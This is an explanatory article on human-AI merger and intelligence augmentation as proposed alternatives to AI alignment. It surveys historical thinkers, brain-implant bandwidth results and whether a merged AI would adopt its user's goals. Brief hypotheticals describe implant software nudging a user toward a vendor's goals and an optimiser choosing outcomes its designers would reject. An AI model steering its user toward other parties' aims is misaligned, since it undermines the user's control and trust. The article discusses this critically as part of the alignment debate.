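# Human-AI merger and intelligence augmentation as alternatives to AI alignment

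## What merging with AI means and where the idea came from

Human-AI merger and intelligence augmentation are two related responses to the prospect of very capable artificial intelligence. Most AI safety research tries to change the machines. Supporters of augmentation propose to change people instead, or to join people and machines so closely that the two no longer compete. Their proposed methods include brain electrodes, everyday AI software, genetic selection, and copying a human brain into a computer. Some supporters want this to replace AI safety research, while others want it because they think safety research needs smarter researchers.

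### Terms

Intelligence augmentation is any method of improving people's ability to think or solve problems, whether through tools, implants, biology or emulation (running a computer model of a particular person's brain). A spreadsheet counts, and so would a drug that improved memory. Merger is a narrower idea. It means a close, lasting coupling of a person and an AI system, meant to make them act as one agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has augmented their thinking but hasn't merged with the chatbot, because they can ignore its answer and stop using it.

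Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because programmers can check and correct a system's output only while they can follow its work. An older name for this task is the control problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* as the problem of ensuring that superintelligent agents would be safe and beneficial. Direct alignment means work on the goals and behaviour of AI systems rather than on people.

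Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, which is close to the definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). A method that kept people level with AGI could still leave them far behind a superintelligence, so a promise to "keep up with AI" means little until its author specifies which kind of AI.

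Competition, in this debate, means that separate AI systems outperform people at work, at research and in the pursuit of power. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, the ethicist Aksel Braanen Sterri expects little demand for ordinary people's labour once AI becomes better and cheaper at most tasks. In research, whoever makes the discoveries also sets their direction, including how the next AI system is built. Competition for power worries people most, because a system that seeks resources or influence could take them from people who want the same things. An AI system could put people out of work or outpace their laboratories without being hostile, just by doing the job better.

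### From Ashby's amplifier to Altman's essay

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated the idea as an engineering problem in the 1950s. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he observed that human intelligence has a ceiling, since testers had found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200. He thought looking for a genius to solve society's problems was as pointless as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves, when the real advance in physical power came from the steam engine. He noted that a modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, although his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. The same ratio of ten thousand to one, applied to an ordinary mind, would give an IQ of a million.

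To show that a machine could exceed its designer, Ashby treated problem solving as selection, or picking the right answer from many possible ones, and split it into two stages. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them selects one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equal options. This small selection leads to a larger one of 15.6 bits when his secretary finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. In Ashby's plan, people would likewise state what they wanted from society, for instance fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and a machine would search for a form of organisation that stayed stable under those conditions. He knew that a blind search was hopeless, because trying every combination of a thousand settings with a hundred values each would take a time "almost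 beyond thinking". But if the machine could fix each setting separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second, and he argued that social and economic problems often split up in this way.

The amplifier in this scheme is a separate machine that its user controls only through the list of conditions. It would settle on any society that met those conditions, including one its designers would hate for reasons they forgot to list. Ashby's design therefore offers an enormous gain in ability but does nothing to solve the alignment problem.

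J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, proposed a closer union between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms living in close union, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no brain had thought before. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He argued that a computer could take over the clerical part of this work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the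 results.

Licklider attached two reservations that later enthusiasts have tended to drop. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, which made symbiosis an interim stage. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

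Douglas Engelbart, working at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea of a partnership between people and computers into a research programme with a 1962 report. The published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. It listed four means: physical tools, language, methods of work, and the training needed to use the other three. Engelbart wanted to improve the trained person, tools, language and methods together as one system. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages out of old drafts. Besides saving typing, it would let writers rearrange drafts easily, so they would be more willing to write down thoughts in any order and could follow more complicated trains of argument. Engelbart also remarked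 that a person affects the world only through "limited motor channels", meaning speech, hands and the body's other movements, and half a century later this had become the main argument for brain implants.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected augmentation to survival. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, after which prediction would fail. He named four routes to it: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and judged them probably much easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people. He thought a direct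 link to the brain would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second if engineers could place a very large number of electrodes with great precision.

Vinge favoured amplification and had hoped it would also prove safer, but by the end of his essay he could not say that it would. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, which is a serious objection to the whole programme because a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an amplified human one.

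In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom included forms of human augmentation among five possible paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it), and better networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. He doubted that interfaces would lead to superintelligence because they carry substantial health risks, eyes and ears already bring in information at a rate that is hard to beat, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. He also didn't expect people to download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

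Elon Musk took the opposite view of interfaces. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he predicted a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence and said it was "mostly about bandwidth", above all how fast the brain can send information out, as Fortune (2017) reported. Musk was then starting Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Tim Urban introduced to many readers in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*.

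Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, gave the idea its current name later that year. In *The Merge*, he wrote that the merge had already started, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He thought it could take many forms, from electrodes to a close friendship with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, whereas members of a single team can care about one another. The alternative he saw was for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over control. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he described OpenAI's aim as tools that augment people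 and do not replace them, according to The Nation (2026).

### Three claims that people run together

In the Dubai speech Musk said that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", in the wording that Zipkin reported for the magazine Entrepreneur. The phrase joins two different hopes, that AI will stay under control and that people will stay useful. Add Bostrom's interest in enhancement and the case for augmentation turns out to rest on three separate claims:

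- Augmented people can keep pace with AI.
- An AI system joined to a person takes on that person's goals.
- Smarter people could solve alignment.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose an implant lets a stockbroker trade as fast as any independent AI system. The company that sells it earns a fee on every trade and has trained the software to increase the number of trades, and the broker gradually comes to want what the software nudges her towards. She has kept pace with AI, but the AI has not taken on her goals, and her trading speed does not help anyone find a method of alignment.

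Suppose a man's implant contains an AI that acts only on intentions he has consciously formed. The AI serves his goals faithfully because it never acts without him, but he falls behind an independent system that completes thousands of steps while he makes up his mind. The implant doesn't make him better at research, and the restriction that keeps it faithful is useless for a system with no person in it.

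In another hypothetical case, governments halt AI development for thirty years while a generation of genetically enhanced scientists grows up, and these scientists find a reliable way to align AI. The superintelligence they build outperforms them at everything, so no human has kept pace with it. Its good behaviour also doesn't come from being connected to a person. When the scientists connected older AI systems to volunteers, the software kept pursuing the targets its programmers had set.

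Altman's argument from conflict depends on shared goals, since two parties of equal ability can still fight over the same thing. As evidence that the merge has begun, he wrote that the algorithms behind social media optimise for what their creators tell them to, and that he found it very hard to resist what they pushed him to do. This example counts against him, because the user was closely coupled to the software and his goals still gave way to the company's. Within days of Altman's essay, the software developer Alex Hudson raised a related doubt in *We're not in the merge* (2017), pointing out that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. If merger works only with an AI that already wants that, somebody has to do a good part of the alignment work beforehand.

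Musk later separated the hopes. "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind," he said at a Neuralink presentation quoted in *Wiring the Brain for AI*, and he offered the implant as a chance to go along for the ride. An AI is benign only if its makers have solved alignment or been lucky. On that reasoning, the implant protects people's place in the world once AI is safe, but doesn't replace the work of making it safe.

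Bostrom relied only on the claim that smarter, more competent people would manage the transition to superintelligent machines better. In The Conversation he wrote that enhancing human biological cognition before building such machines was perhaps the most attractive path, but he denied that this would let anyone keep up with them, because the limits of machine hardware far exceed those of any cortex. This is the most modest of the positions and probably the easiest to defend, although it assumes that people would use their extra intelligence to manage the transition carefully and not merely to bring it about.

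### Questions to put to each proposal

The gain from any method of augmentation should be measured on the work at issue, such as research, because test scores can mislead. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of 1993, yet nobody would have called that pair superintelligent. Comparing the same person with and without the method can show whether it makes better alignment researchers, but testing whether it lets people keep pace with AI requires comparing the augmented person with the best AI system working alone.

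A gain also has to arrive in time. A method could work in one volunteer before enough people have it to make a difference, and for genetic methods the children must also grow up. Licklider's range of ten to five hundred years shows how poorly even a well-placed observer could estimate the time available.

It is also unclear whether the combined system would serve the values of its user, the company that trains the software, or a government that regulates or requires it. Even the user's own values may change. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vastly greater could have with its earlier self. The usual term for this danger is value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that it or others would not have endorsed beforehand.

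Each method also brings its own risks. Surgery can injure the patient, and an expensive enhancement could produce the elite that Vinge's reviewer feared. Bostrom pointed out that even successful enhancement has a drawback, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so hasten the day when machines overtake them. He accepted the earlier date in return for having more capable people in charge. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the improvement in their judgement about AI outweighs the loss of time to use it.

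## Connecting brains to AI with implants and ultrasound

Advocates of brain implants as an answer to AI argue that people communicate with computers too slowly. A person typing or speaking to a chatbot sends a few words per second at most, while two computers can exchange millions of characters per second. If fingers and vocal cords cause the delay, an electronic link that bypasses them should let people work closer to a machine's speed. Musk had this in mind when he said that merger was mostly about bandwidth, the amount of information a link can carry per second. Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher who expects technology to free people from the limits of the biological brain, takes a similar view. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

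After Neuralink's second human implant, Musk forecast rates of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. His forecast assumes that people form thoughts far faster than their bodies can express them, and that they will express more as the hardware carries more. Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses the term "BCI I/O myth" for the belief that meaningful communication speeds up in step with the interface's capacity. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) distinguishes how many signals the hardware can record, how much brain activity software can interpret, and how fast a person can choose and confirm what to express. A company could use a thousand times as many electrodes without helping anyone decide faster what to say.

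### How an interface reads and writes signals

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. According to Ashlee Vance's profile of him in LIFE Magazine, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement.

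Software called a decoder then turns the pulses into commands. To calibrate it, the user tries to make particular movements while the software records which neurons fire. When similar patterns appear later, the decoder estimates which movement the user intends and moves a cursor to match. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports, based on the company's own statements, that users begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. This kind of implant does the job of a mouse, since it detects the movement a person is attempting but has no direct access to the reasoning behind it.

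Decoding speech is harder because the software has to distinguish words that someone is trying to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. Jiang therefore argues that users must be able to select and confirm what the system sends on their behalf, and confirmation takes time.

Writing to the brain means making neurons fire, for example by passing a small current through an electrode. Doctors already treat patients this way. Jiang cites implants that detect abnormal activity in epilepsy or Parkinson's disease and respond with a pulse. Jiang also cites a 2021 experiment in which artificial touch sensations improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Neuralink plans a vision implant called Blindsight. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, Musk said in January 2026 that it was ready to launch once regulators approved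 it. He expected its resolution to be low at first. These devices produce sensations or correct faulty brain rhythms, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to put a fact or a line of reasoning into someone's head.

### Measuring the speed of a link

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits per second within a few years of Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes two early experiments. In 1952 Hick asked people to respond to one of several signals and found that each doubling of the number of choices added the same delay, which implies that people take in information at a constant rate. Fitts applied the idea to movement by expressing the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and dividing it by the time the movement took.

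Researchers who test brain interfaces often use a measure called achieved bitrate. The computer highlights one target on a grid or keyboard, the user tries to select it, and the test repeats until time runs out. The formula is:

**bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds**

N is the number of targets. The logarithm gives the information in each selection, and the formula leaves out one target because a working keyboard needs a delete key. It subtracts wrong selections from correct ones because the user would need another selection to undo each mistake. Suppose a woman with an implant chooses among 36 targets and makes 60 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute. Each selection is worth log₂(35), or about 5.13 bits, so her rate is 5.13 × 58 ÷ 60, or about 5 bits per second. With 30 wrong selections instead of 2, her rate would be about half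 that.

This kind of score depends heavily on the number of squares in the grid. With 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so one correct click per second scores nearly 10 bits per second. The computer also chooses every target, so the test measures how quickly the user can point and gives little evidence of how quickly she could work out something worth communicating.

Information rates for written language are calculated differently because English is predictable. A reader can often guess the next letter, and Shannon estimated that each character carries only about one bit of new information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) applies this estimate to an advanced typist who copies 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, she makes ten keystrokes per second, which comes to 10 bits per second. The achieved-bitrate formula counts each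 keystroke as a free choice among all the keys, so with a 30-key keyboard it would give the same typing nearly 50 bits per second. That would overstate her rate, because typists slow down sharply when the letters are random.

Estimates for speech also depend on the method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for English narrated at 160 words per minute, but their table also lists 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, from a study by Coupé and colleagues (2019). Coupé's team measured the information in each syllable given only the one before it, whereas Shannon's readers could use all the preceding text to guess what came next. Anyone comparing an implant with speech needs to know which method produced each number.

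### Results in people, and plans

Neuralink has published the fastest cursor results of the companies discussed here. Some of the threads in its first implant pulled back from Arbaugh's brain, but he still reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on the fan site ElonX. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that the second recipient had 39 per cent of his electrodes working. The same article gives 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second for three patients with earlier, wired devices in a 2017 Stanford study.

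By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. The company said that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants had reached that range. One, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week and used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Others typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each matched to a letter. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm caused by the device. All of these figures come from the company, which chose which participants to highlight.

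In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the stage meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. This permission is not approval of the implant itself. The trial will enrol people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and will test how well they can operate digital devices and how safe the implant is over the long term. More than 30 people had already taken part in the company's studies, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

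A separate research group had two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, type by attempting finger movements. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the one with the spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 1.8 bits per second, roughly a fifth of an advanced typist's rate.

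The table lists these results alongside ordinary communication. It includes a test of Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026). The figures for typing with an implant are calculated from the reported speeds at one bit per character. Only rows with the same counting method are directly comparable.

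| Activity | Bits per second | What counts as information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced typing, 120 words per minute | 10 | Characters of English text | Zheng and Meister |
| Narrated English, 160 words per minute | 13 | Characters of English text | Zheng and Meister |
| Implant typing, 22 words per minute | 1.8 | Characters of English text | Scientific American |
| Neuralink typing, up to 40 words per minute | 3.3 | Characters of English text | Tesla Mag |
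| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables | Zheng and Meister |
| Mouse, able-bodied average | 8–10 | Neuralink's cursor test | Tesla North |
| Neuralink cursor, Nick | Over 10 | Neuralink's cursor test | Tesla North |
| Mouse, pointing study | 4.8–6.4 | Difficulty of reaching the target | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance* |
| Brainfingers headband | 0.3–0.5 | Difficulty of reaching the target | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance* |

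Neuralink's best participants have caught up with the average mouse user at moving a cursor, but implant users still write much more slowly than a good typist. People using an ordinary mouse score 8 to 10 bits per second on one test and around 5 or 6 on another, so a company can raise its reported score by several bits per second through its choice of test.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by placing its device inside a blood vessel. This spares the brain tissue, but the electrodes sit further from individual neurons and pick up a blurrier signal. The company raised $200 million in November 2025, according to Observer. The available comparison of its speed deserves some suspicion because it comes from a competitor, Paradromics. That company's *Think Fast* claims that its Connexus device carries over 200 bits per second, "orders of magnitude" more than systems like Synchron's. Taken literally,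 that would put Synchron at about 2 bits per second or less. The 200 figure comes from a benchmark Paradromics designed, which measures how much information the device can carry rather than how fast a person can communicate through it.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. It announced $252 million of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Merge proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to carry signals in and out with ultrasound, which reaches deep into the body. Existing ultrasound scanners can follow blood flow in the brain, but blood flow lags behind neural activity by a second or more, so a fast link would need molecules that respond to that activity more directly. This is still a research plan, and the company said in its launch post that it was thinking "in decades rather than years", Observer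 reported.

Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic reported that the company was still experimenting on mice and showed visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap.

Conduit is trying to turn thought into text with a headband. Its staff record volunteers' brain activity while the volunteers write or do other tasks, then train a model to predict text close in meaning to what each person wrote. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that the similarity between predicted and actual meaning rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in hours of data. The trend is encouraging for a company that can afford the recordings, but a similarity score doesn't measure how often the model gets a sentence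 wrong. Bashkansky predicts that people will instruct AI agents by thought in 2027, that work on writing to the brain will only be getting under way in 2030, and that AI will feel like an extra limb in 2035.

### Where the bottleneck lies

A faster link between brain and computer helps only if the existing link is the slowest part of the system, and Zheng and Meister argue that for healthy people it isn't. They reviewed measurements from typing, games, laboratory tests and memory contests and concluded that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, of which the brain uses about one in a hundred million to decide what to do.

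Their best evidence comes from tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorises a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, and one record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between studying the cube and turning it. If their hands were the main obstacle, studying should take much less time than turning. Memory contests give similar rates. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes absorbed about 5.

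Zheng and Meister also answer some objections. They argue that people with photographic memories would win every memory contest, yet the champions remain slow. They also calculate that an artist known for drawing whole cities after a helicopter ride would have taken in only about 4 bits per second on a 45-minute flight, even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles. The eye's resolution drops steeply away from the centre of gaze. Many people still feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, because they fill in the rest from the knowledge that they could look there if they wanted to.

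If they are right, a healthy person with even a perfect implant would communicate at about the speed of conversation. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain link than by telephone. At 10 bits per second, someone communicating nonstop for 16 hours would send about 72 kilobytes, or roughly 115,000 words of English. Musk's million bits per second would be 100,000 times faster than a person could communicate.

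Critics have disputed both the size of this limit and its meaning. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics puts the ceiling higher, at less than 50 bits per second across a range of tasks. Zheng and Meister's own table partly supports him, listing 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects during half a second. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) collected estimates of human information rates and judged them accurate only to about a factor of ten. They also cite estimates of 40 and 52 bits per second for conscious or cognitive processing. A ceiling of 50 would leave room for a useful implant several times faster than typing, but Musk's forecast is 20,000 times higher than that ceiling.

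Jiang makes the more basic objection that all these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies on tasks with fixed rules, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. How fast such a stream might be remains an open empirical question. The measure also leaves out most of what the nervous system does. When a skilled solver turns one face of a cube, the decision may contain only a few bits, but the spinal cord, muscles and sense of touch also handle a great deal of fine control. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes how fast people make choices that affect the outcome, not the brain's total computing speed.

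Jiang still doubts that an enormously faster stream exists. The mammalian brain grew several thousandfold in volume as it evolved, yet its main rhythms stayed at much the same frequencies in small and large animals. One explanation he considers is that the brain has to coordinate its timing with the muscles, whose basic chemistry changed little. This is suggestive, but we can't tell from a rhythm's frequency how much information the neurons can process in each cycle.

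A better reply on behalf of merger accepts the limit and tries to work around it. Bashkansky compares decoded thought to a weak GPS signal, which becomes useful when combined with a map of the roads. Suppose a woman looks at a badly labelled chart, and the AI system, which has information about her project, can list eight things she is likely to want. Her brain signal then has to supply only three bits to pick one, and the AI system can carry it out. A slow link can therefore start a lot of work, just as Ashby's man with two plumbers needed to supply only one bit to set his secretary searching the directory.

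But the extra work comes from the AI, and the woman could have picked from the eight options with a keyboard. The less information she supplies, the more the result depends on the AI's guess about what she wants. An interface could also pass along signals she never chose to send, such as surprise, fatigue or a word she decided against. These would tell the AI more about her without helping her direct it any faster. They also matter for who would be in charge of the combined system.

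*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) presents a simple model of a similar worry. Kitamura assumes that any processing that makes a decision truly the user's own must take place in her brain, and that the brain can exchange information with the machine no faster than its own capacity allows. If the brain's capacity is Φ, the joined system can process at most g(Φ, Φ) of genuine consent, where g increases with both the brain's capacity and the flow of information. Improving the machine doesn't raise this limit, so AI ability, which grows exponentially in the model, eventually passes it. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and Kitamura doesn't measure Φ or g. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a supporter of merger must hold either that some decisions made outside the brain can still be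 the user's own or that the brain itself can grow. Kitamura chooses growth and proposes adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, although he thinks larger ones would put the user's identity at greater risk.

### Damage, connections and missing code

Many more electrodes would still be useful. Brain signals are noisy and spread across many cells, so a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover even a slow stream of commands accurately. With more recordings, software could estimate the speed, force and grip of an intended movement, while a simple system offers only a few commands such as left, right and click. But Arbaugh came close to the speed of a mouse with most of his electrodes inactive, which suggests that the number of electrodes was not the main constraint on cursor control.

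The number of connections may matter much more for improving thought itself. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advocates making people much more intelligent as the way to get through the creation of AGI. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he wrote that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and guessed that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million, which is at least 100 times as many. He gives no experimental evidence for that threshold, and nobody has built an implant with close to enough connections to test it.

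Surgeons can't close this gap by inserting 100 times as many of today's electrodes, because each electrode damages the tissue it enters. Benson-Tilsen says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and he calls the ratio of neurons killed to neurons recorded "the butcher number". A patient may reasonably accept some damage in a small region to be able to use a computer. But if each of a million connections did similar damage in the areas used for reasoning, the patient could lose more ability than the device added.

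In November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface that might reduce this damage. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new cells, and light would write to them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). A patent describes a design that the inventors need not have built. For its existing threads, Neuralink planned to move to high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to a post by Musk quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Faster surgery would let more people get the implant, but it would not raise the number of connections each brain can tolerate.

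Even a safe device with a million connections would need something useful to send. Benson-Tilsen considers this the fundamental problem with linking brains to computers, because programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals to help a person think. Connecting a brain to a calculator would add little, since the user can already read the answer on a screen. To help a mathematician find a new proof, the software would have to change how she forms and combines ideas, and neuroscientists have no specification for that.

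Jiang argues that copying the activity of a concert pianist's brain into a beginner's would produce a pattern that was wrong for the beginner's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Learning adjusts all of these together through repeated mistakes and corrections. A stimulator might speed this up by giving better feedback, but the beginner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write factual or abstract knowledge directly. This would probably be hard too, because, as Bostrom points out, each brain represents concepts in its own way.

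Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because connected neurons already have ways of organising themselves usefully. One proposal is to wire distant areas of the same brain together. Long-range nerve fibres take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which he takes as a sign that fast communication between areas matters for intelligence. Wires or optical fibres could carry more signals than nerve fibres, and carry them faster.

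A brain-to-brain link would do the same between two people, with many thousands of electrodes in each. Benson-Tilsen guesses that it might need about a hundredth of the connections required within one brain, or around 10,000. The pair might share half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. If so, they would communicate faster than speech allows, since their neurons would interact before either person had chosen what to say. But he admits it isn't clear that the pair would be much better at hard philosophical problems than two people talking. Electrodes would also miss much of the two-way signalling at natural connections between neurons, which may be important for learning. The proposal involves no AI, so it could support only the claim that smarter people might solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in genetic methods.

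### Restoring ability and exceeding it

A paralysed person gains a great deal from an implant because her brain can still form intentions that her body can't carry out. The implant lets her act on them, and her speed rises towards that of other people. If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy person's hands and voice already convey nearly everything she can decide to express, so she would gain much less from the same implant. Steady progress in the medical trials is therefore weak evidence that healthy people will be able to use implants to keep up with AI.

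Nick's score comes closest to exceeding normal ability because it beat Neuralink's average for able-bodied mouse users. But an average is easier to beat than a practised user's best, and the test measures only one skill. The fastest typing Neuralink reports from its implants is a third of an advanced typist's speed. Neither Neuralink's published results nor the finger-typing study shows a participant communicating better overall than a healthy adult, or provides evidence that an implant improves anyone's reasoning.

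Showing such an improvement would take a different kind of trial, one that compares how well healthy volunteers do demanding work, such as checking a proof or finding a fault in a large program, with and without the interface. The AI software would have to be the same in both cases, or it could account for the whole difference. Opening a healthy person's skull for such an experiment is hard to justify. A headband requires no surgery, so a company like Conduit could run the comparison long before Neuralink could.

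## Whether a person joined to an AI would stay in charge

If engineers solve these problems and build a safe, fast link that both reads from the brain and writes to it, the AI will be able to influence the person as well as the other way round. Supporters of merger therefore have to explain why the person's goals would win. They expect the AI to take on its user's goals, as Musk claimed in a 2016 interview quoted in Long (2021), *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*. He said that once everyone who wants a link can have one, nobody need fear a dictator AI, "because we are the AI collectively".

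### The argument from the brain's layers

Musk's explanation draws on brain anatomy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, a set of older structures that he associates with appetite and emotion. Yet most of the cortex's effort goes to satisfying the limbic system. In his view, phones and laptops already form a third layer that serves the other two. He gave the example of dating apps, which use a great deal of computing power to serve a simple urge. He suggested that a far more capable AI could serve the layers below it in the same way, with people as its "source of will".

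Tim Urban's article on Neuralink describes how being joined to an AI might feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", so someone with an AI layer would say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the simple limbic system directs a cleverer part of the brain for a lifetime, so greater intelligence evidently isn't enough to put one part of a mind in charge of the rest.

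Musk's anatomy needs correcting, though, because it resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution stacked a limbic system on a reptile's brain and a neocortex on top of both. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes rejects that theory in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all three layers. In his account, more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, produces useless output at first and learns from experience. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically specified instincts and sends the reward signals that train the learning part. A human brainstem might reward high social status, for example, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, and each animal's cortex learns accordingly.

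Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites some evidence for this division. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. But the essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

If Byrnes is right, the cortex serves the older system because that system has trained it from the start of life. An AI system from a laboratory would already be trained on signals that a company chose. Connecting it to a brain would give it new information but would not by itself replace its goals. Byrnes lists drives that a programmer might build into a brain-like AI, such as increasing a company's bank balance. He also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says no one knows how to implement it.

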